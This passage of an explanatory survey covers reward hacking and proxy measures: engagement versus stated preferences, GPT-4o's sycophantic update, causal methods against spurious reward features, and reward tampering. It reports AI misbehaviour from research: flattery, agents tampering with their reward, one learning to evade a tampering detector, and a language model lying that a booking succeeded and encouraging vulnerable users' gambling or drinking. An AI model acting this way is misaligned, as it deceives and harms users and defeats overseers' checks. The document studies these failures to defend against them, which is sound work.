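1. Assume that users value half of the notifications that the algorithm chooses. Milli and colleagues also use a half, since this figure mainly sets the scale.
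2. Compare these with notifications sent at random, which Milli and colleagues assume have no value. Suppose people click on 7% of the random ones and 10% of the chosen ones. The worthless half of the chosen ones then accounts for 3.5 of the 10 points, so 65% of clicked notifications are valued.
3. Suppose people reject 2.8% of clicked notifications with "See less often". All these rejections fall on the worthless 35%, so the rejection rate for worthless clicked notifications is 2.8/35 = 8%.
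4. Suppose people reject only 0.4% of the notifications that they both clicked and liked. Then 0.4/8 = 5% of these are worthless, and a like after a click means a 95% chance of value.

The anchor therefore defines "value" as whatever makes people less likely to press the button. A few accidental presses have little effect. If 5% of the rejections fell on valued notifications, the figure for likes would be 97.5% instead of 95%.

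A systematic error is much worse. Suppose some notifications are flattering but worthless, and people reply to them with thanks and reject only 1%. The analyst would conclude that just an eighth of these notifications are worthless, when all of them are. A recommender optimising the resulting score would send more flattery.

The second step is also fragile, and the estimate for clicks depends on this step rather than on the anchor. Milli and colleagues warn that if the algorithm was built to attract clicks, people may click more for reasons other than value. The method would still count those extra clicks as evidence of value.

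### The test on Twitter

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of notifications to millions of users. An early version of the graph had no arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often", although people often click on a notification to find out what it is before rejecting it. With that version, most behaviours appeared to be signs that the user did not value the item. The table gives the estimated probability of value after each behaviour, starting from 0.5.

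| Behaviour | Without the arrows | With the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opening from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liking | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeting | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Opting out of notifications | 0 | 0 |

A still simpler model, which assumed that the behaviours were independent of each other given value, produced mostly negative probabilities, a clear sign that its assumptions were false. The final graph yielded finer distinctions that would be hard to write by hand. For example, a long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (0.91), but not if the user was already in the app (0.64).

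The model's estimates fit what the researchers expected, but this is weak evidence because they had revised the graph until it met those expectations. They recommend comparing the estimates with surveys, and using them to choose notifications and observing the effect, but they did neither. The figure for lingering is also a reason for caution, because people linger on tempting content too.

### Engagement and stated preferences

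*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 Twitter users who installed a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Because everyone judged both sets, differences between people could not explain the results.

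Participants liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked the political ones less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). It left readers feeling worse about their opponents.

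Engagement was thus a tolerable guide to stated preferences for tweets in general but a bad one for political tweets. This would fit Kleinberg and colleagues' model if political tweets are more moreish than others, but the study did not measure that. It also did not follow the effects over time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### The GPT-4o update

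In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the company changed several things at once, the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

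Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and people who tried the new model in an experiment seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users were also more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response.

The return visits cast doubt on the idea that visits reveal utility. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people stay away from a product that makes them worse off, but the trial users came back more often. Either impulse also drives visits, or the users sincerely wanted something that was bad for them.

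In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That might not be enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and that some people kept returning to ChatGPT for many hours a day, with devastating consequences. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, the remaining users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A measure of long-term satisfaction could have favoured keeping the model.

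### Whether stated preferences are any better

Surveys and ratings are proxies too. Economists have often trusted people's choices more than their answers, because answers may not predict what people do and may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear. A thumbs-up rating is also a statement of approval, and optimising for it contributed to GPT-4o's flattery of users.

Ranking by stated preference can also have side effects. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets this way, the top ten contained less anger and less political hostility. This was almost entirely because the new ranking removed tweets from the other political side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. With so few tweets to choose from, there may have been no civil ones from the other side to include.

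Surveying users some time after a conversation would detect harms they regret but miss false beliefs they still hold. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. In the few cases where users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and it went badly, they often regretted it immediately. But most of those who had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, and acted on them still held those beliefs.

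The best reply to the objection is that a measure can be biased and still be useful, provided its bias differs from that of another measure. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, describe each item by its enrichment u, the value it gives the user, and its temptation t, its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards:

choice score = λ_C u + (1 − λ_C)t,

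rating score = λ_F u + (1 − λ_F)t.

The key assumption is that λ_F is greater than λ_C, because people reflect more when they rate an item than when they choose one. Suppose λ_C = 0.25 and λ_F = 0.75, and an item has a choice score of 0.7 and a rating score of 0.5. Solving the two equations gives u = 0.4 and t = 0.8, so the item is less enriching than even its rating suggests. If the two weights were equal, choices and ratings would contain the same information and nobody could separate u from t.

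In simulations with 1,000 users, recommendations based on this model gave users more enrichment than those based on clicks or ratings alone. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumes. Another test used real film ratings with simulated choices, and assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment. Neither test can show whether real people's ratings are more reflective than their choices. That seems plausible for a film someone has finished, but less so for a thumbs-up given seconds after a compliment.

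Platforms can also combine survey and engagement data. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys mainly for diagnosis, since survey answers are far scarcer than engagement data. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower reported satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. Using surveys this way puts less optimization pressure on them than training a system to raise survey scores.

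Neither approach will detect a harm that people never recognise. To detect one, a designer needs evidence that does not depend on the user's opinion, such as whether what a chatbot led the user to believe is true.

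## Training reward models to follow the causes of quality

Even when labels record sound judgements, a reward model can learn the wrong criterion from them, such as an answer's length. Several research groups have designed training methods meant to make the score depend on what caused the judgement rather than on features that merely accompanied it.

Most of these methods aim at counterfactual invariance, a property that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined for predictors in general. Let Z be a feature that should not matter, such as length, and let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had had the value z, all else being equal. A reward r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

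r(T(z)) = r(T(z′))

for all values z and z′. This does not require the score to be uncorrelated with length. If long answers happen to be more accurate, an invariant reward will give them higher scores on average, but padding an answer will not raise its score.

### What an altered pair requires of the score

The reward in the earlier example is az₁ + bz₂, where z₁ is truthfulness and z₂ is confident tone. The two are equal in every answer in the data, so the labels determine only the sum a + b, say 1.

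Now take the answer "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, I think" and rewrite it as "The Sydney Harbour Bridge definitely opened in 1932". Both are true, but the second scores 1 higher on confident tone. A designer who thinks tone should not matter labels the pair a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where σ is the Bradley-Terry probability. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ = 0, and rises to 0.81 at Δ = 1 and 1.13 at Δ = 2. Here Δ = b, so the pair requires b = 0, and therefore a = 1.

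The conclusion holds only if the rewrite changed nothing else. Suppose the editor made an answer more confident but also cut a necessary qualification, which lowered its truthfulness by 0.2. The tie label then requires b − 0.2a = 0, which gives a = 0.83 and b = 0.17. The reward model now rewards confidence, because the tie label implies that the extra confidence made up for the lost truthfulness.

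### Penalising dependence on a named feature

Clean rewrites are hard to produce, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a consequence of invariance that shows up in ordinary data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the idea to reward models. Under their causal graph, a reward that is invariant to length must also be statistically independent of it. They sort answers into bins by length and train the reward model to minimise

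−E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′).

The first term is the usual loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the prompt x. The sum runs over all pairs of bins, and P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ, including in average, spread and shape. A larger λ puts more weight on independence.

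Wang and colleagues tested this unconditional penalty against a conditional one, which compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers and rejected answers only with other rejected ones. In one test, a user asked a question and tentatively suggested the right answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response 80% of the time and to the start of the rejected one otherwise. They then trained a language model on each reward. All 50 sampled responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. Because the user's suggestion was always correct, the test measures overuse of a stock phrase, not willingness to endorse mistakes.

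How the researchers built the data can explain why the conditional penalty did better. A perfect reward would give 1 to every preferred answer and 0 to every rejected one. It would average 0.8 on answers with the phrase and 0.2 on answers without it, so the unconditional penalty would penalize it. The conditional penalty would not penalize it, because among preferred answers it gives 1 with or without the phrase.

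Veitch and colleagues prove that the right form of independence depends on how the feature came to be associated with the label. If people judge a text, and a common cause links the feature to their judgement, an invariant predictor's output is independent of the feature. If the label helped to produce the text, or if the association is purely spurious and comes from how the data were selected, the output is independent of the feature conditional on the label. A penalty that enforces the wrong form may fail to produce invariance or discard useful information.

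Wang and colleagues' other results were mixed. They trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept. For restaurant reviews and the concept of price, the conditional penalty raised accuracy on reviews that did not mention price from 59% to 97%. For film reviews and the concept of acting, it lowered accuracy on reviews that did not mention acting from 76% to 55%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 90%. On a test of discrimination by age, race and gender, the unconditional penalty reduced the average bias from 0.121 to 0.058.

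Independence is also weaker than invariance. A reward could favour long answers to coding questions and penalise long answers to casual questions by the same amount. Its scores could then have the same distribution in every length bin, even though every score depended on length.

### Splitting the representation

The MMD penalty requires a list of the features to ignore. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without one. A reward model normally computes its score from h, a list of numbers in which the language model summarises the prompt and answer. Their method, CausalRM, converts h into two parts, a causal part z_c and a non-causal part z_n, and computes the score from z_c alone. The loss is

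L_pref + λ₁KL_c + λ₂KL_n + λ₃L_rec − λ₄L_adv.

- L_pref is the usual preference loss, computed from z_c.
- KL_c and KL_n limit how much information each part carries, by penalising its distance from a standard normal distribution.
- L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from both parts together, which discourages the model from simply throwing information away.
- L_adv is the loss of a second predictor, which tries to guess the preference from z_n. Training adjusts this predictor to make L_adv small and the rest of the model to make it large, so that z_n ends up useless for predicting preferences.

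Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two earlier methods. GoalRM trains the representation to distinguish preferred from rejected answers, and InfoRM limits how much information the representation holds without splitting it. The first four columns of the table show the percentage of pairs each method ranked correctly. The last two show how often a model trained on each reward solved mathematics problems. "New" means datasets the reward model was not trained on.

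| Reward model | Maths pairs | Maths pairs, new | Dialogue pairs | Dialogue pairs, new | Problems solved | Problems solved, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

InfoRM ranked pairs almost as well as the standard model, yet training on it lowered the share of problems solved from 66.9% to 48.0%.

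To test resistance to a spurious feature, the researchers added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. If they added it to each answer independently, the answer with the prefix was the preferred one in about 94% of pairs where only one answer had it. In the test data, 30% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones had the prefix. Compared with training on clean data, the standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, InfoRM's by 4.0 and CausalRM's by 1.7.

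The loss function does not explain this success, because nothing in it marks the prefix as spurious. Since the prefix predicts the label, L_pref favours keeping it in z_c, and L_adv drives it out of z_n. In effect, the method treats whatever predicts preferences as causal. The limit on information in z_c may have helped to exclude the prefix, but it might not exclude another feature. If truthfulness and confident tone always occur together, no split of h can reveal which one the labellers cared about.

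### Training on rewritten answers

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) identify the causal features but not the spurious ones. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, and then to rewrite answers so that one quality at a time gets better or worse. The reward model should score an improved answer above the original, and the original above a worsened one.

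Crome also needs ties. Paraphrasing an answer is the obvious way to make one, but a paraphrase may accidentally change the content. Srivastava and colleagues instead attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. A long and a short answer about cookery are equally useless to someone asking about tax, so the pair is a tie. The full loss is

−Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where the first sum covers the original and rewritten pairs, the second covers the ties, and λ = 1. Of the new pairs, training uses only those that an ordinary reward model ranked wrongly or was unsure about.

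The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs, for models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers unrelated to the question.

| Training method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
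| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

In the Bradley-Terry version, Crome's average lead over RRM shrank to 2.0 points, and it did worse on hard chat (65.8% against 69.2%). On reWordBench, which alters the wording or formatting of pairs without changing their meaning, Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, although it had not trained on any of them. Its advantage over the ordinary model also grew with the number of answers per prompt. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 28% of the time and the ordinary model's 14% of the time with 4 answers, compared with 45% and 22% with 32 answers.

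Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal features and grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious ones. One of these conditions is that changing a causal feature never changes a spurious one. Real rewrites violate this condition because making an answer clearer often changes its length. The ties are meant to correct for this, but they can fail. A reward equal to relevance × (quality + length) satisfies all the ties because it gives a score of 0 to every answer paired with an unrelated question, but it still rewards length in relevant answers. In practice, models trained with the ties were more robust than one trained on the rewritten pairs alone.

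*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) targets five spurious features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. When neither answer in a pair has one of these features, a language model rewrites the rejected answer to include it, and the new version is still labelled as the worse answer. After training on such pairs, reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. Even before this training, the models had favoured flattery less often than people did.

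The way these pairs are built makes overcorrection likely. Suppose the preferred answer is truthful and plain, the rejected one is false and full of jargon, and the reward model puts weight a on truthfulness and b on jargon. The scores then differ by a − b, so the preference loss keeps falling as b drops below zero, and the model learns to penalize jargon instead of ignoring it. With a tie between two answers that differ only in jargon, the loss would be lowest at b = 0.

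Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that language models acting as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Comparisons that rely on such a judge, including Crome's test with GPT-4, may therefore reward some of the same faults.

### Measuring an attribute's effect by rewriting twice

Before removing a bias, a designer should check that it exists. The simplest check is to compare the average scores of long and short answers, but long answers may also be better researched. Rewriting each answer to a different length would solve this problem if the rewrite changed nothing else.

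*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) rewrites each text twice to correct for unintended changes made by the rewriter. The paper demonstrates the problem with film reviews, adding typing errors to 30% of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. Whether a review begins with a vowel should not affect its score. One review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

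Let Re(y, w) be answer y rewritten so that the attribute has the value w, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. The estimated effect for an answer that has the attribute is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and for an answer that lacks it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Averaging over all the answers gives the attribute's average effect on the reward. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

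Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must simply add to the attribute's effect. GPT-4o fixes typing errors in both directions, so the first assumption holds for those fixes. That assumption would fail for length if a rewriter added facts when lengthening answers and removed them when shortening. The two rewrites would then differ in content as well as length, and the estimated effect of length would include the effect of the facts.

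For several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues made their test pairs with the double-rewrite procedure, reward models still preferred the wordier answer 60% of the time. RATE also measures only the reward model, so it cannot show how far a policy trained on that model would exploit a small effect.

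### Features that are partly informative

All these methods work best if a feature is either a cause of quality or irrelevant to it. Length often fits neither category, because a longer answer may contain useful detail or only padding. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. They say that whether to count the influence of enthusiasm on helpfulness as spurious depends on the application.

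*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows what can happen when a correction ignores the useful part. The paper tests the reward model FsfairX on "easy" pairs, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" pairs, where the better answer has the plainer one. One correction subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and another estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. The paper's own method, CIRM, finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with five features of style, including length and bold text, and fixes them at their median values whenever the model scores an answer. It requires no retraining.

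| Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Average reward at each length subtracted | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the average reward at each length mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. CIRM avoided this by hardly changing the scores, but it was still of some use for labelling training data. A language model trained on FsfairX's labels beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 49.7% of the time. The win rate rose to 51.2% with CIRM and fell to 47.1% with the subtraction. When the evaluation adjusted for length, the subtraction helped more, raising the win rate from 37.8% to 43.1%, compared with 39.5% for CIRM.

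A designer can reduce the problem by defining the unwanted feature more narrowly, for example as sentences that repeat earlier ones rather than as length. Even then, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that spurious features are correlated with one another, so suppressing one can shift optimisation pressure to another.

### Causes of the label and causes of welfare

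In these methods, "causal" refers to what causes people's judgements. Yang and colleagues call a feature spurious if it is not causally related to human labels, and Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that "true" causality means what the user believes to be true. The methods can therefore correct how the learned reward depends on labels, but they provide no information about how people's judgements depend on welfare.

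Cheng and colleagues assigned flattery at random, so their results show that it caused the higher ratings for flattering advice, and these methods alone give no reason to remove it. List formatting is harder to classify. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two answers was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Lists may help readers or may only look organised, and the labels are the same in both cases.

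A designer can still declare flattery spurious and train the reward model to ignore it. Suppose the tutoring company collects ratings from lessons in which it randomised both flattery, f, and the quality of explanations, q. A reward model that exactly captures the causes of the ratings will learn 0.25q + f, and a tutor trained on it will lower learning by 0.25. If the company makes the reward invariant to flattery, the reward becomes 0.25q, and the tutor stops flattering, sets q to 0.25, and raises learning by 0.25.

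The company could justify that choice only by testing what students had learned, because the ratings favour flattery. The same tests would show that the reward should penalise flattery rather than just be invariant to it. A reward that matched learning would be q − 0.5f, which also puts four times as much weight on explanations.

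## Removing the agent's influence over its own measure

A reward that matches student learning can stop matching it once the tutor finds a way to influence the measurement. The tutor might coax students into giving higher ratings, leak the quiz, or alter the program that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this reward tampering. An agent can tamper with the reward function or with its inputs. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, then stops driving.

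Penalising tampering works only when someone detects the tampering. Several researchers have instead looked for ways to train agents that gain nothing by tampering, which requires knowing how an agent's actions can affect its reward.

### Influence diagrams and the path test

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph of a decision problem. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices. Diamond utility nodes represent the quantities, such as rewards, whose expected sum the agent maximises. Circular chance nodes represent everything else. Solid arrows represent effects, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses.

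Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to find instrumental control incentives. Suppose an agent observes pa and then acts. It has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy,

E[U(X_a) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

Here U is total utility, and U(X_a) is what utility would be if X had the value it would have under some action a, while everything else followed from the agent's actual choice. In other words, controlling X separately would change the agent's utility.

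A diagram with one decision allows an incentive to control a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. A student's mood meets this condition if the tutor's flattery affects mood and mood affects the rating. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the effects along it may be zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule incentives out.

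When an agent makes several decisions, a variable may affect utility only through the agent's own later choices. The only reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative. In Ashton's experiment, the barometer reading affects the dog's reward only through the dog's own choices. Pressing the button makes the reading less informative, so an optimal dog would not press the button, but DQN learned to press it. The path test describes what an optimal policy could gain, but a flawed learning algorithm can produce tampering that gains nothing.

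### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a small gridworld in which an agent pushes one diamond and two rocks around. The designer wants only the diamond in the goal area. At each step the agent receives

θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area),

where θ_d and θ_r are each +1 or −1. By mistake, they start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. Passing the user's tile corrects both. The agent can also step on two other tiles that flip the parameters one at a time.

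An action can affect the later parameters, which affect the later reward, so by the path test the agent may have an incentive to tamper with the parameters. Everitt and colleagues consider several ways to remove arrows from this path. The rewards in the table are those the formula gives once the agent has moved everything it wants into the goal area.

| Agent | Arrow removed | Behaviour | Reward received per step | Reward intended per step |
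|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Judges plans by its current parameters, and foresees its later choices | Later parameters → reward | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Judges plans by its current parameters, and ignores later changes to them | Also later parameters → later choices | Passes the user and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
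| Learns the user's intended parameters | Actions → parameters used for reward | Visits the user at once and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

An agent that judges plans by its current reward parameters no longer benefits from flipping one. But if it foresees its own later choices, it still has a reason to protect those parameters. If the user corrects them, the agent will later gather the diamond, which counts as a loss under its current parameters.

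An agent that ignores later changes to its parameters plans as if its current parameters would govern all its future choices. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. In the gridworld, its route happens to pass the user, but it would not make a detour to be corrected.

An agent that learns the intended parameters does have a reason to make the detour, because the user's correction is evidence about what the user wants. The designer must specify in advance how such evidence relates to what the user wants, and a mistake in that specification can make the agent dismiss a valid correction. The agent also has an incentive to get more information, perhaps by forcefully interrogating the user. A related design uses the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had been acting instead of the agent.

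These results assume that the reward parameters have no direct effect on the rest of the world. That would be false if, for example, an agent could change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

In another version of the gridworld, the agent can add fake diamonds to its observations, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, instead of from the image. The agent can use its memory of earlier observations to tell real diamonds from fake ones. The reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may learn to form beliefs that the function misinterprets.

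### Feedback on an action not taken

An agent usually receives feedback on the action it takes, so an action that corrupts the feedback also raises its own score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action taken from the action evaluated. At each step the policy independently generates an action a, which the agent takes, and a query action k, which it does not. A supervisor rates how desirable k would be, including its long-term consequences, and training adjusts the probability of k accordingly.

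Suppose the policy works half the time, with a true approval of 1, and tampers half the time, with a true approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next score. With ordinary feedback, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. With decoupled feedback, the extra 10 appears half the time whichever action is being scored, so working averages 6 and tampering averages 5.

The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the true approval of the query and c the corruption caused by the action taken. A standard training update is proportional to the score times g(k), the gradient of the log-probability of k. Because a and k are independent in a given situation,

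E[(δ(k) + c)g(k)] = E[δ(k)g(k)] + E[c]E[g(k)].

The average of g(k) is zero because the probabilities of all queries must add up to 1. The corruption therefore adds nothing to the average update.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
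|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that about 6% of episodes involve accidental knocks. The detector had worked well on an agent not trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

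The approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward, so the experiment did not test mistaken approval. The proof also assumes that corruption raises the scores of all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score only of queries about themselves. Persuasive text may well fall into this category, because a person has to read an answer to judge it, and the answer may be written to win their approval for itself.

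### Ignoring an effect or penalising it

Sometimes the designer wants an agent to affect the reward through one path but not another. For example, the designer may want a recommender to earn clicks by finding articles that suit its readers, but not by changing their tastes. Both methods for this problem use a twin network, which contains two copies of a causal graph with the same random disturbances. One copy represents the outcome of the agent's actual decision, and the other represents what would have followed from a baseline decision, such as doing nothing.

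An impact penalty subtracts an amount that grows with the difference between the two copies in some protected variable. A path-specific objective calculates the reward from the actual copy but takes the protected variable from the baseline copy. In an Alignment Forum post, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with an impact penalty as trying not to influence the variable, and one with a path-specific objective as not trying to influence it.

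The tutor example shows the difference. The tutor raises ratings by 0.25q + f, where q is the quality of its explanations and f is flattery. Suppose flattery raises ratings only by lifting the student's mood, and good explanations also lift mood a little, so that the change in mood is m = f + 0.15q. The remaining 0.1q of the increase in ratings comes from students noticing that they have understood. The baseline is a lesson with q = f = 0, the impact penalty is λm²/2, and the cost of effort is still (q² + f²)/2.

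| Objective | Flattery | Explanations | Change in mood | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | 1.00 | 0.25 | +1.04 | −0.25 |
| Impact penalty, λ = 1 | 0.49 | 0.17 | +0.51 | −0.07 |
| Impact penalty, λ = 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Impact penalty, λ = 200 | −0.01 | 0.10 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Path-specific objective | 0 | 0.10 | +0.02 | +0.10 |

With a small impact penalty, the tutor still gains by flattering students, but with a very large one it becomes slightly rude in order to cancel the cheering effect of its own explanations. In a more serious example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender with an impact penalty discourages users from developing new interests. The path-specific tutor neither flatters students nor tries to keep their mood at the baseline.

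But to use the path-specific objective, the company must know how much of the effect on ratings passes through mood. Experiments that vary only q and f give the total effects, 0.25 and 1. The company would also have to record mood and control for anything that affects both mood and ratings, such as motivation. The problem is harder over several time steps. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effects in their multi-step setting, although a designer with a good simulator can calculate them.

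Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if it lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. Cutting the path therefore removes the intention, but the agent may still cause the outcome by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt simulated a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in tastes without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Path-specific objectives are safe only if the protected variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm.

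### Language models trained on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that learned to manipulate the simulated users who rated it. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with these users, each played by a second language model that rated the replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

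In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the users didn't see the failure. They gave low ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The model's reply influenced the rating through the user's belief about the booking.

In another setting, users discussed problems such as drinking or gambling with a chatbot therapist. Some of them, whom the paper calls gameable, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving the rest appropriate advice. It told the groups apart using background notes that described users as easily convinced or independent.

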